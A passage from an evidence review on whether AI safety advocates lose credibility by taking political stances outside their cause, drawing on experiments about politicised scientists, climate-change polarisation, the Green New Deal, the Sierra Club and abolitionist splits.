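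The essay's apparent author replies that Stallman is a warning. He had many excellent ideas, but communicated so poorly that he repeatedly hurt his own cause, and eventually had to resign as president of the Free Software Foundation. The author says that some people in AI safety resemble him. They are cleverer than others on technical questions, conclude that they are cleverer in general, and then feel free to be annoying or hurtful, or to take on ten problems at once.

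That may well be true, but it has little to do with sincerity, since hardly anybody thinks Stallman is only pretending to care about free software. His case shows that a remark can offend people or persuade them that the speaker has poor judgement. An AI researcher who is confidently wrong about housing gives an economist some reason to doubt what the researcher says about superintelligence, even if the economist thinks the researcher is sincere. Only bad or abrasive remarks do this kind of damage, whereas if people took any remark on a second subject as a sign of distraction, good remarks would hurt the speaker too.

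### Scientists who take sides

Alabrese and colleagues also ran an experiment on how political remarks affect trust. They showed 1,704 Americans five invented profiles of scientists. Each profile gave a gender, research field, seniority and university, followed by a Twitter biography and a real tweet. The biography and tweet made the scientist look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10, and the neutral one scored highest on average. The table gives the differences from the neutral scientist's average rating.

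| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Respondents were also 42% less willing to read an opinion piece by the strongly Republican scientist and 11% less willing to read one by the strongly Democratic scientist. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The size of these effects may depend partly on which tweets the researchers chose, and a profile with a single tweet makes politics more prominent than it would be among hundreds of posts about research.

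Democrats did not rate scientists lower for expressing Democratic opinions. They would have if respondents had been reacting to distraction, because a post about immigration takes as much attention whichever side it is on. The result fits the package deal much better. Republicans' lower rating of strongly Republican scientists fits it less well, but Republicans may dislike stridency in scientists of any party.

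None of the profiles involved an impending catastrophe, so respondents had no particular reason to find a scientist's other interests suspicious. A direct test would show people the same warning about AI from speakers who post about nothing else, who also post about chess, or who also post about immigration, then ask whether they think the speaker believes it. The chess posts would be used to measure the effect of distraction without politics.

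Some of the results suggest that scientists can't avoid the penalty just by giving up politics outside their field. A scientist whose field matched the subject of the political tweet did no better than one whose field didn't. In another task, respondents saw an economist sharing either uncontroversial theory or new research on how certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans found the economist 12% less credible when sharing the migration research, while Democrats found the economist 9% more credible. An expert can therefore lose one party's trust even when she speaks only about her own subject. A safety researcher who calls for licensing laws may lose credibility in a similar way, and the field has to accept that risk because licensing is one of its goals.

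Other researchers found much less harm. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes a survey in which John Kotcher and colleagues asked 1,235 Americans to read a biography and one Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist called Dave Wilson. Depending on the version, the post only described new evidence, called for action in general, or argued for a specific policy. Wilson's credibility fell only when he argued for more nuclear power stations, and not when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired ones.

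As one of the researchers explained in The Conversation, participants rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political, and the study did not include openly partisan ones. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The findings are fairly encouraging for load-bearing politics, although the result for nuclear power suggests that reception depends on how popular the demand is. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomes the findings but warns scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they like.

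Endorsing a candidate is about as partisan as a scientific body can get. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of Nature by 0.85 standard deviations on being well informed and by 0.63 on being unbiased. These are large effects, bigger than the existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters on the first question and about equal to it on the second.

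The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, at a time when Americans were searching for news of the Delta variant more than ever. In the group that had read about the design, 37% of Trump supporters asked for Nature's article. Reading about the endorsement instead reduced that share by 14 percentage points. The endorsement hardly raised Biden supporters' trust in Nature, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's mind about either candidate.

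Zhang reconciles this with Kotcher's results using a scale that Donner proposed. At one end scientists explain facts, further along they favour a policy, and near the other end they recommend political tactics such as voting for a particular candidate. On this scale, a researcher who supports limits on computing power is close to Dave Wilson, and a safety organisation that endorses a senator is close to Nature. The scale describes advocacy that grows out of a scientist's own subject, so a tweet about the Middle East has no obvious place on it. The profiles in *Politicized Scientists* are a better guide to such tweets, and they suggest a moderate loss of credibility, mostly among the other party's supporters.

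### When conduct contradicts the warning

The experiments that come closest to testing sincerity are about climate researchers who use a lot of energy themselves. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes surveys in which about 3,000 Americans read about a researcher who advises an audience to fly less and save energy at home. An audience member then asks about the researcher's own habits.

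Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the exercise with 3,646 people and added a policy recommendation. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher scored 0.51 with a modest, efficient home and 0.07 with a large home and a high energy bill. The equivalent scores in the earlier surveys were 0.55 and 0.00. Support for the researcher's policy also fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most of the six policies tested.

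One of the six statements used to score credibility was "I believe the researcher's advocacy is sincere", so these experiments partly measure whether people think a speaker is sincere. But another was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with their advice. Participants could hardly agree with that after reading about the energy bill, so part of the drop in credibility came from how it was measured.

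A post about zoning doesn't contradict a warning about superintelligence the way a high energy bill contradicts advice to save energy. The AI equivalent would be somebody who warns that superintelligence may kill everyone while helping a company build it. One commenter on the essay calls safety-minded people who joined AI companies "enablers". Those people may answer, perhaps rightly, that they can do more good from inside, but an outsider could reasonably find their jobs harder to reconcile with the warning than their views on housing. A resignation like Jacob Coxon's looks consistent with the warning.

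Audiences also objected less to a researcher's flights than to waste at home, perhaps because the job requires travel. If listeners judge politics the same way, they may forgive a safety campaigner more easily for lobbying on export controls, which is part of the job, than for joining an argument about feminism.

Changing their behavior could also restore researchers' credibility. In a separate study of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described researchers who had flown often or wasted energy at home but had since changed. Even partial reform brought their credibility close to that of researchers with small footprints. Participants heard about the lapse and the reform together, so the study doesn't show how quickly a real audience would forgive. But it gives some reason to think that a prominent person who has long voiced stray opinions could still gain credibility by stopping.

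### The cost to colleagues

Zhang's experiment also measured how one endorsement affected trust in other scientists. Trump supporters who heard about it rated American scientists in general 0.13 standard deviations lower for being informed and 0.16 lower for being unbiased. These drops were only about 15% and 25% as large as the drops in Nature's own ratings, but most of the scientists they affected had no part in the endorsement. The news had no detectable effect on whether people believed that humans cause climate change.

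Kotcher and colleagues saw no noticeable harm to scientists in general when Dave Wilson spoke up. An obvious explanation is that nobody had heard of him, whereas people may think Nature represents science. Zhang cautions that less famous publications might not cause this wider harm.

AI safety probably lies somewhere in between. Few voters could name anyone in it, so most stray remarks will go unnoticed outside the field. But a congressional aide who follows AI may know only three or four people who warn about extinction, and could easily treat any one of them as typical. The harm to the field as a whole then comes mostly from what a few people say, and a strict rule for everybody else would achieve little.

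### The weakest item on the list

An opponent needs only one bad remark to attack an organisation's credibility. If each position an organisation took had an independent 10% chance of containing something easy to ridicule, an organisation with two positions would have a 19% chance of having at least one that did, and an organisation with ten would have a 65% chance. Sensible positions carry this risk too, because the opponent chooses what to quote and how to present it.

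Listeners who aren't hostile may also think less of strong arguments when they hear them alongside weak ones. If a lawmaker judges a briefing by the average quality of its arguments, a briefing with two arguments rated 9 and 8 out of 10 scores 8.5, and adding a third rated 3 lowers the score to 6.7. If the lawmaker adds the ratings instead, the third argument raises the total from 17 to 20.

Psychologists have found something like averaging, called the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes people's judgements more moderate than the relevant information alone would justify. *Consumers’ Beliefs about Product Benefits* (Meyvis and Janiszewski, 2002) reports that irrelevant details about a product weakened people's belief that it would deliver its main benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the details were irrelevant. One proposed explanation is that listeners assume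 a speaker mentions only what matters, but *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed the data behind that idea and found weak support at best.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that having to justify a judgement could make the dilution effect worse. Lawmakers constantly have to justify themselves, so they might be more prone to it than most people, although the results of an experiment about predictions may not apply to a meeting with a lobbyist.

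Extra benefits can also dilute a message. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski found in 2007 that people think a method works less well for one goal when it also serves others. Exercise seems more useful for losing weight when that is its only advertised benefit than when it is also said to slow ageing. Likewise, a pause in AI development might seem a weaker protection against extinction if campaigners add that it would save jobs and lower electricity bills. But people sometimes value a method more because it serves several goals, so a campaign would have to test its own message. This research also concerns several reasons for one policy, whereas an opinion about the Middle East isn't offered as a reason for anything. The experiments on irrelevant information are closer to that case.

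### Nonpartisan organisations

The essay's rule for organisations has the best experimental support. Nature's endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and had almost no benefit. American tax law already bars charities from endorsing candidates, so the rule would mainly affect advocacy groups and political committees, along with institutional statements on subjects such as a war or a court ruling. Organisations can also follow the rule easily, because one board decision covers every official account.

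*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* tentatively makes an exception for endorsements related to AI safety, but this would allow the kind of endorsement that Zhang's experiment tested. Nature's editorial endorsing Biden was about the pandemic and the treatment of science, which are as close to the journal's central concerns as AI policy is to a safety organisation's. The endorsement still reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal.

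Endorsements can do things the experiment didn't measure, though. Nature was trying to persuade readers, whereas a political committee can pay for advertisements, help a sympathetic candidate win and make other politicians wary of opposing it. Surprise also matters, since trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely as among those who were sure Nature had made one. A committee that exists to support candidates would surprise nobody by endorsing one, which is a reason to keep electoral work out of organisations that publish research or brief both parties.

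The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 test this exception. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI laws in each state, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Three months later, the former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, announced a rival, Public First, which favours safeguards on AI and planned a separate committee for each party. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

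Supporting candidates from both parties is probably the least partisan way to take part in an election. The public may still see it as partisan, particularly if most of the money helps one side, or if an AI company's donation gets more attention than the cause. An organisation that stays out avoids these problems but lets its opponents spend $100 million unopposed.

The behaviour of politicians after the election would be better evidence of who was right than a count of winners, because committees like to back candidates who were going to win anyway. The exception would look like a mistake if Republicans who had favoured AI regulation began to avoid safety organisations because allied money had gone to Democrats. It would look much better if members of both parties whom the committees had supported went on to sponsor the same bill. But the effects of the money would be hard to separate from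 those of the summer's AI incidents, which gave politicians their own reasons to act.

### Restraint for people in public roles

It is sensible for people in AI safety to be more restrained about other causes as they become more visible, because a remark can only reduce trust in the field among people who hear it. An engineer with forty followers can comment freely on zoning, but an institute director who testifies before Congress should think carefully first.

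Credibility depends on the tone of political statements as well as their subject. Republican respondents in *Politicized Scientists* penalized moderately Democratic scientists less than strongly Democratic ones. A campaigner who can't give up politics could therefore lose less credibility by being milder, although only silence would avoid the loss entirely.

Silence also has problems. If people learn that safety figures have been told to keep their opinions to themselves, they may start to guess at them, and will probably guess that the opinions are worse than they are. An opinion that comes out later will also be a surprise, and surprise made the reaction to Nature's endorsement worse. Many leading figures have already posted their opinions for years, and deleting the posts would look as if they had something to hide. Ordinary professional reticence is easier to defend, since people don't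 accuse judges of deceit for declining to discuss elections.

A rule of silence also becomes less informative as more people follow it. In the example of 200 speakers, staying on topic raised a listener's confidence because insincere speakers did it less often. If everybody stays on topic, the listener's confidence remains at 50%. Any sincere person who does go off topic will look worse than before, because fewer sincere people do so.

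Experts may already hold back more than they need to. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to estimate how much trust scientists lose by expressing political opinions on social media. They guessed 30% on average, but the measured loss was 16.6%. A new rule could make safety researchers even more cautious, and some of what they held back might be useful. For instance, the worry that AI will concentrate power can sound like ordinary left-wing politics. A cautious employee might keep quiet about it, even though it could be central to the danger.

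The rule could help or hurt recruitment. The essay acknowledges that AI safety attracts people who love to argue and find it hard to ignore a wrong opinion. Some talented people would rather stay out of public roles than accept the rule. But a conservative considering the field might be put off by colleagues who post left-wing opinions every day, and would welcome the rule. There seems to be no data on which group is larger. A rule that is stricter for more visible people would at least put few limits on newcomers.

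The rule's main weakness is that it is hard to enforce. The field has no central authority, and its best-known figures often run their own organisations or write independently. California, where many people in AI safety work, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Academia gives some idea of how well an informal norm works. The 128 scientists generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions within their own field and inappropriate outside it, and believed their colleagues agreed. Yet the tweets in the same study show academics in general taking sides on subjects beyond their expertise.

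An organisation can still choose who speaks for it. It could send a colleague who dislikes online arguments to the committee hearing and let the others carry on as they are. That would protect its credibility in the meetings that matter most without requiring anyone to control what the rest of the movement says, though it wouldn't help with famous people who speak only for themselves.

### Champions in both parties

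The essay's proposal to cultivate champions on the left and the right is a way to gain trust, while restraint only avoids losing it. The experiments on scientists give the proposal some support. Republicans rated a moderately Republican scientist 3% more credible than a neutral one and were 12% more willing to read an opinion piece by that scientist. Adding "proud patriot" to the Twitter biography of the economist who shared research on migrants' health restored some of the trust Republicans had lost.

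These results also show why it would be awkward for the movement to rely on champions while telling its own spokespeople to stick to one cause, a rule the champions would break. A conservative champion reassures conservatives because they can see that the champion shares their other opinions. Someone who never mentioned religion, guns or taxes would reassure them much less. A senator couldn't stick to one cause anyway, since the job requires taking positions on many issues.

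An AI safety organisation can work with champions who also back other causes if outsiders understand that those champions do not speak for it. Working with a Republican senator who supports AI regulation and opposes abortion does not commit the organisation to a position on abortion, provided that it works just as openly with a Democrat who holds the opposite view on abortion. If all its champions came from one party, the organisation would appear to endorse that party's other positions too.

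Some commenters on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* doubt that the right can supply enough allies. One argues that the left is already hostile to AI, that the right mostly wants to support industry and win an arms race, and that safety advocates missed a large opportunity by keeping their distance from the left. The essay's apparent author replies that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, and that this is a poor basis for an alliance about superintelligence. The author also names Republicans who have expressed serious concern about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Ron DeSantis and Marjorie Taylor Greene.

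Both can point to real politicians, since Bernie Sanders takes extinction seriously too. But a list of names shows little about how much influence each one has. Greene fell out with Trump and left Congress in January 2026, so her support may now do little to reassure the Republicans whose votes the field needs. A politician's support helps only while their own party still listens to them, which the field can't control.

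## Climate change and the claim that other causes made it partisan

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* bases its call for champions in both parties on the history of climate change. Climate campaigners asked people to protect the planet for their children, which is about as universal as a message can be, but American politics still split over climate change.

The essay gives three reasons climate change became partisan. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened certain industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars making climate change look like a left-wing obsession. The remedies resembled things the left already liked, such as regulation and international cooperation. Activists then took up one unrelated cause after another, which confirmed some Republicans' growing suspicion that the campaign was never really about the climate.

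Only the last reason concerns second causes, and the essay presents it as having made an existing problem worse. Its argument therefore requires only that activists deepened the partisan split, not that they started it. Polling dates are a good test of who started the split but a much weaker test of who deepened it.

### When the parties split

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the share who said they already had. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

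| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2002 | 47% | 57% | 10 |
| 2005 | 41% | 64% | 23 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

*Climate-Change Views*, an article by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, puts Republicans at 47% and Democrats at 46% in 1997, the year governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. By 2008, the parties were 34 points apart.

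Most of that gap opened because Democrats became more convinced. Their share rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. Republicans shifted more on another question. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% to 59%, while the share of Democrats who thought so fell from 23% to 18%. If activists put Republicans off, that could explain the Republican shift on the second question, but not the Democratic shift on the first.

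Politicians split over the environment before voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes. Dunlap describes a modest difference between the parties' scores from 1970, a noticeable one after Republicans won the House in 1994, and a "chasm" in the decade before 2008. Among the public, from the early 1970s until the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment.

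This history complicates the essay's point about remedies. In the early 1970s people often called environmental protection a "motherhood" issue that would unite Americans, and Republican president Richard Nixon signed several of the country's most important environmental laws. Regulation became a left-wing remedy partly because Republicans moved away from it, starting with the Reagan administration in the 1980s, which called environmental rules a burden.

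### Industry and party leaders

According to Grist's *Poll*, the Republican Party turned towards climate denial in the mid-1990s with help from oil, gas and coal companies. Dunlap says that conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began attacking both the evidence and the proposed remedies in the 1990s, particularly in 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted. He thinks their campaign against climate advocates, especially Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, helped make Republican leaders sceptical, and that ordinary Republicans followed.

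One pattern in the polls fits this explanation. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found that among liberals and Democrats, the better educated were more likely to accept the science and worry about climate change, while among conservatives and Republicans the effect of education was weaker or reversed. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so they have more chance to learn their party's position.

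The order of events can't show how much each campaign contributed to the partisan split, and a commentator might have attacked Kyoto without an oil company's encouragement. But the order does make it unlikely that activists' other causes played much part in starting the split.

The 2008 election raises a problem for the essay's proposal about champions. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016) describes Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, as holding nearly identical positions on climate change. McCain had proposed laws to cut emissions, and Dunlap wondered that spring whether his nomination would change Republican voters' minds. He was about as prominent a champion as climate campaigners could have had on the right. He lost, and by 2010 the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun had fallen by 13 points. Gallup interviews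 only about 1,000 people each year, so some of that fall may be due to chance, but the share of Republicans who blamed human activity also fell, from 40% to 31%.

Dunlap and colleagues attribute much of the change to fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks and donors such as Charles and David Koch, who campaigned against climate legislation. In 2009, groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement with some of the same funders, turned general anger at the new president against the climate bill. The recession also made people less concerned about climate change.

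Environmental groups had concentrated on partnerships with corporate leaders at the time, rather than a sprawling left-wing campaign, and critics later blamed them for not building support among ordinary people instead. So the worst two years for Republican opinion before 2016 came while the movement was following something like the essay's advice, with a fairly narrow demand and prominent allies in business and both parties.

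### When climate groups widened their aims

The Sierra Club, which calls itself America's largest grassroots environmental organisation, has broadened its aims several times. Karpf (2025), a scholar of social movements who sits on the club's board, recounts this history in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*. For its first sixty years or so, the club focused almost entirely on public lands. It took up pesticides and toxic waste in the 1960s, and the unequal effects of pollution on poorer and minority communities in the 1990s. From about 2005, environmental groups concentrated on climate change and became more openly progressive. Karpf says they did so because Republican elites had already turned against them.

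The Sierra Club later took up causes further from the environment. The New York Times dates the club's embrace of racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights to Donald Trump's first term, from 2017. In a statement quoted in Sierra Club (2020), the club's director wrote of its "substantial role in perpetuating white supremacy". Its board endorsed reproductive justice, which includes abortion rights, in June 2022 (Sierra Club, 2022). The 34-point gap already existed in 2008, so these causes can't have created it.

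The change around 2005 is harder to dismiss, because the gap grew from 23 to 34 points over the next three years. Karpf also has an interest in blaming Republicans for it. But the Republican share only went from 41% to 42% in those years, while the Democratic share rose by 12 points. If progressive politics had been driving Republicans away, their share should have fallen. The success of Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* could explain why Democrats in particular became more convinced. Gore would have looked partisan even without a second cause, because he had been the Democrats' candidate for president.

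It is less clear whether the later causes deepened the split. The gap was the same in 2016 as in 2008 and then grew by 20 points in the decade when the Sierra Club took up its new causes, which fits the essay's argument. However, Republicans were less sceptical than usual in 2016, and the gap grew by only 13 points when measured from 2015. Trump, who has called climate change a hoax, also led the Republican Party for most of that decade. Republicans had already become much more sceptical between 2008 and 2010 without any comparable change in what climate groups campaigned on.

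Another poll suggests that any effect is smaller. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports results from the Pew Research Center, which has asked for a decade whether the federal government should do more about climate change. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said it should. That 56-point gap is at most 5 points above its lowest level, since it has never been below 51 in Pew's surveys. A better test would be to ask Republicans what they know about climate groups' positions on abortion or policing, then see whether those who know the most have changed their views on climate the most.

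One commenter on the essay thinks its account relies too heavily on recent American news. Citing a poll, the commenter says that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action and half oppose it. If so, voters on the right don't automatically reject climate policy because it involves regulation. This suggests that the American split depended on what American parties and media did, though it doesn't explain why the split happened. The commenter suspects that AI safety will divide nationalists from internationalists instead, which would fit the disagreement between Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders over China.

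### Experiments on joining causes together

Researchers have tested more directly whether other causes make climate policy less popular. The results conflict, partly because they measured support in different ways.

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports a survey of 2,476 Americans from the summer of 2019. In one experiment, each person saw three pairs of climate packages and chose the better one in each pair. A computer assembled the packages at random from a list of social programmes, economic programmes, forms of carbon tax, costs and political sponsors. Because every feature appeared alongside every other, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a package's chance of being chosen.

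Affordable housing raised that chance by 11 percentage points compared with having no social programme. A $15 minimum wage added 9 points, free college tuition 8 and government health insurance 7. Among the economic programmes, a job guarantee added 12 points, unionised clean-energy jobs 10 and retraining for fossil fuel workers 6. Health insurance and free tuition made Republicans less likely to choose a package, but there was no clear sign that housing, the minimum wage or any of the economic programmes did.

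These gains are large, but they come from a forced choice, so people who would vote against both packages still had to pick one. If a voter who doesn't care about the climate picks the package with cheaper housing, that choice counts as support for a climate package, even though the voter might like the package just as much without the climate part. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which additions people like than of how many people would back the whole package.

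*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring that. In 2021, the researchers asked 2,521 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to rate four climate policies from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". One group saw the policies alone, and the other groups saw each policy combined with something else. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

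| Addition to the climate policies | Change in overall support |
|---|---|
| Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on rich households or public health insurance | 0.00 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice, such as a commission on how policies affect women and racial minorities | −0.05 |
| A pause in new federal environmental regulations | −0.08 |

No addition significantly raised support. The social justice policies reduced it by about 0.09 among most conservatives and did not raise it among liberals. The pause in regulations, which was meant to attract conservatives, mainly reduced support among liberals. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like. If so, an AI safety group could not offset the effect of a left-wing second cause by adding a right-wing one, and would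 probably annoy both sides.

The experiments agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, several economic additions barely changed Republican or conservative support, although health insurance reduced Republican support in the first. The clearest losses among conservatives in Marshall's experiment came from policies about race and gender, which Bergquist and colleagues did not test. The evidence supports a narrower rule than the essay's "not one take more", because promising better jobs seems much less risky than taking a side on questions of identity.

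Some economic policies added to a climate package may be part of the climate cause rather than a second cause. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) expect fossil fuel companies to attack any climate reform as harmful to people on low and middle incomes. In the forced-choice experiment, household costs reduced support more than anything else. Raising monthly energy bills by $55 instead of $10 made people 21 points less likely to choose a package. A policy that pays households back could therefore be necessary to pass the climate law. But simply offering to return the carbon tax to the public didn't help in the experiment, so some forms of compensation may not work.

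### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal made climate policy part of a wider national programme, combining investment in clean energy with promises on jobs, wages, housing and healthcare. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) surveyed registered voters just before the proposal became famous and again four months later.

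In December 2018, 82% of the voters had never heard of it. The researchers gave them a short description, and 81% said they supported the idea. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the change by group. Support among moderate Republicans fell from 75% in December to 64% in April, and among conservative Republicans from 57% to 32%. Democrats hardly changed. By April only 4% of Republicans who had heard a lot about the plan supported it, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?*

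This is weaker evidence against adding other causes than it looks, because the December description mentioned only clean energy, better infrastructure, research and job training, and left out healthcare, housing and wages. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) points out that the description also didn't connect the plan with either party, and the researchers expected Republican support to fall once voters knew that Democrats were behind it. Two Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ed Markey, introduced the resolution in February, and the Senate rejected it in March. Republicans could have turned against the plan because of its social programme, its sponsors, or what they heard about it on television.

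Television probably mattered. Support among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week fell from 54% to 22%. Among other Republicans it fell from 71% to 56%, still a majority. However, Fox viewers may be more political and have heard the same criticism elsewhere. Grist also cites a count by Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, which found that more than half of Fox's segments on the plan in mid-February did not mention climate change. Many focused on which politicians were winning.

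Some opponents attacked the Green New Deal for things it didn't contain, such as a ban on hamburgers. Even a campaign that keeps second causes out of its programme can't stop opponents from inventing them. The plan's breadth presumably made it easier to label as socialism, but we can't tell from this episode how Republicans would have treated a plan limited to clean energy once they knew who had proposed it.

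### Trouble inside the Sierra Club

Second causes can also harm a movement by damaging the organisations that take them up. In November 2025 the New York Times argued that this had happened to the Sierra Club (the article's opening appears in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*). It reported that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it had in 2019, had laid off staff in three rounds since 2022, and faced a projected deficit of $40 million. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025) accepted the newspaper's conclusion that the club "did this to itself".

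The club disputes several of the figures. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, puts its current total at 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists. That would be a fall of only about 15% from four million, but she says the club changed how it counts, so neither percentage is reliable. She also writes that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, and that 2019 was a record year that included gifts meant to cover several years. That makes 2019 a misleading starting point, but it doesn't explain the deficit or the layoffs, neither of which her letter disputes.

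Blackford also denies that 108 employees ever worked solely on equity. The newspaper had reported that the club made no political donations, but she says it spent $1.5 million on politics in the 2024 election cycle. She presents equity as part of how the club pursues its environmental aims, arguing that few victories are possible if only a narrow group cares about the environment.

The Sierra Club also had other problems at the time. *Sierra Club's Executive Director to Leave After Rocky Tenure* (Brown, 2025) describes tensions between the director, Ben Jealous, and local chapters, and complaints from managers and the staff union. More than 100 employees had written to the board saying he wasn't prepared to lead the club through a second Trump administration. An environmental group with no interest in racial justice could have had the same dispute about its director.

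Karpf blames the pandemic for more than half of the club's internal problems. The club depends on volunteers to run local groups and elect the board, and they stopped meeting in person. He also thinks its income was bound to fall after Trump's first term, because supporters tend to give generously when they first feel threatened and less when the threat returns. He accuses the newspaper of confusing the club's internal rules with its campaigns, which he says stayed focused on the climate.

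That distinction may help the club less than Karpf intends. He concedes that some attempts to improve its workplace culture failed, including a process for handling disputes that drew many complaints. Blackford says the club has since changed its rules to ensure people know about allegations against them. If the club's wider commitments helped to produce those rules, they used up time and goodwill even though its climate campaigns continued. Staff who join an organisation for several causes may also judge its managers by all of them. Neither Karpf nor Blackford shows how much of the trouble came from these wider commitments.

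A fairer test would compare the Sierra Club with environmental groups that faced the same pandemic and president but kept their aims narrow. Without that comparison, the club's decline is reasonable evidence that wide aims can add to internal conflict, but poor evidence that they caused most of it. The decline is not evidence for or against an effect on Republican voters.

Unrelated politics can also divide people who agree about the main cause. In October 2023 the international account of Fridays for Future, the youth movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strikes, accused Western media in posts about Gaza of misleading the public in Israel's favour. The German branch publicly distanced itself from the posts. Its members still held the same views on the climate, but they had to explain to Germans why an organisation with the same name was saying things they rejected.

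### Facing a rich industry

AI safety advocates also want to restrict a rich industry, part of which already funds a political committee that opposes state AI laws. The climate case suggests that such an industry can help make an issue partisan whether or not activists stay on topic. The essay acknowledges this danger, describing bipartisanship as an unstable equilibrium that opponents will keep trying to upset. But its rules for what people in the field say in public address a fairly small part of the problem.

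More of the damage seems to have come through politicians and the media. Votes in Congress divided years before public opinion on climate change did, so AI safety organisations can watch for a similar split in votes on AI bills. If one appeared, a poll in which Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about superintelligence would be weak reassurance, because polls on global warming showed similar agreement between the parties in 1997.

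Corporate support also offers little protection. Dunlap and colleagues describe companies becoming more willing to accept limits on emissions around 2007, but Congress still failed to pass a climate law. Anthropic's money supports AI safety for now, but the company would have to comply with any law that passed, and its support could weaken as a bill became more specific.

An AI safety bill may become partisan faster than AI safety itself. Climate change took about a decade to divide American voters, which is longer than many people in AI safety think they have, but Republican support for the Green New Deal collapsed in four months. Bergquist and colleagues found that Republicans were more willing to choose a climate package with sponsors from both parties than one with only Democratic sponsors. An AI safety group with a bill ready would do well to find a Republican sponsor before announcing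 it, even if that takes a few weeks.

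## Earlier movements that split, stayed narrow or widened

American climate politics is a single case, and nobody knows yet how it will end. Several older American movements also quarreled over second causes, and their campaigns are over, so we can at least see what they won.

### Abolitionists and the role of women

In May 1840 the American Anti-Slavery Society met in New York and voted 557 to 451 to accept a woman, Abby Kelley, on its business committee. Many on the losing side walked out and founded a rival, the American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society. They included Lewis Tappan, a merchant who, with his brother Arthur, had paid for much of the old society's work.

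Besides objecting to Kelley, Tappan accused William Lloyd Garrison, the editor who led the majority, of "making an experiment upon the public" by attaching many radical causes to abolition. Garrison supported women's rights, attacked churches that tolerated slavery, and thought Christians should not vote or hold office under a government that relied on force. Other abolitionists, including James Birney, wanted to elect people who would end slavery.

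Garrison's supporters and their opponents both believed they were protecting the society's original aim. His supporters denied that they had added anything. They argued that the society's constitution admitted "persons", so a rule against women would have been new, and that a duty to vote would have been new too.

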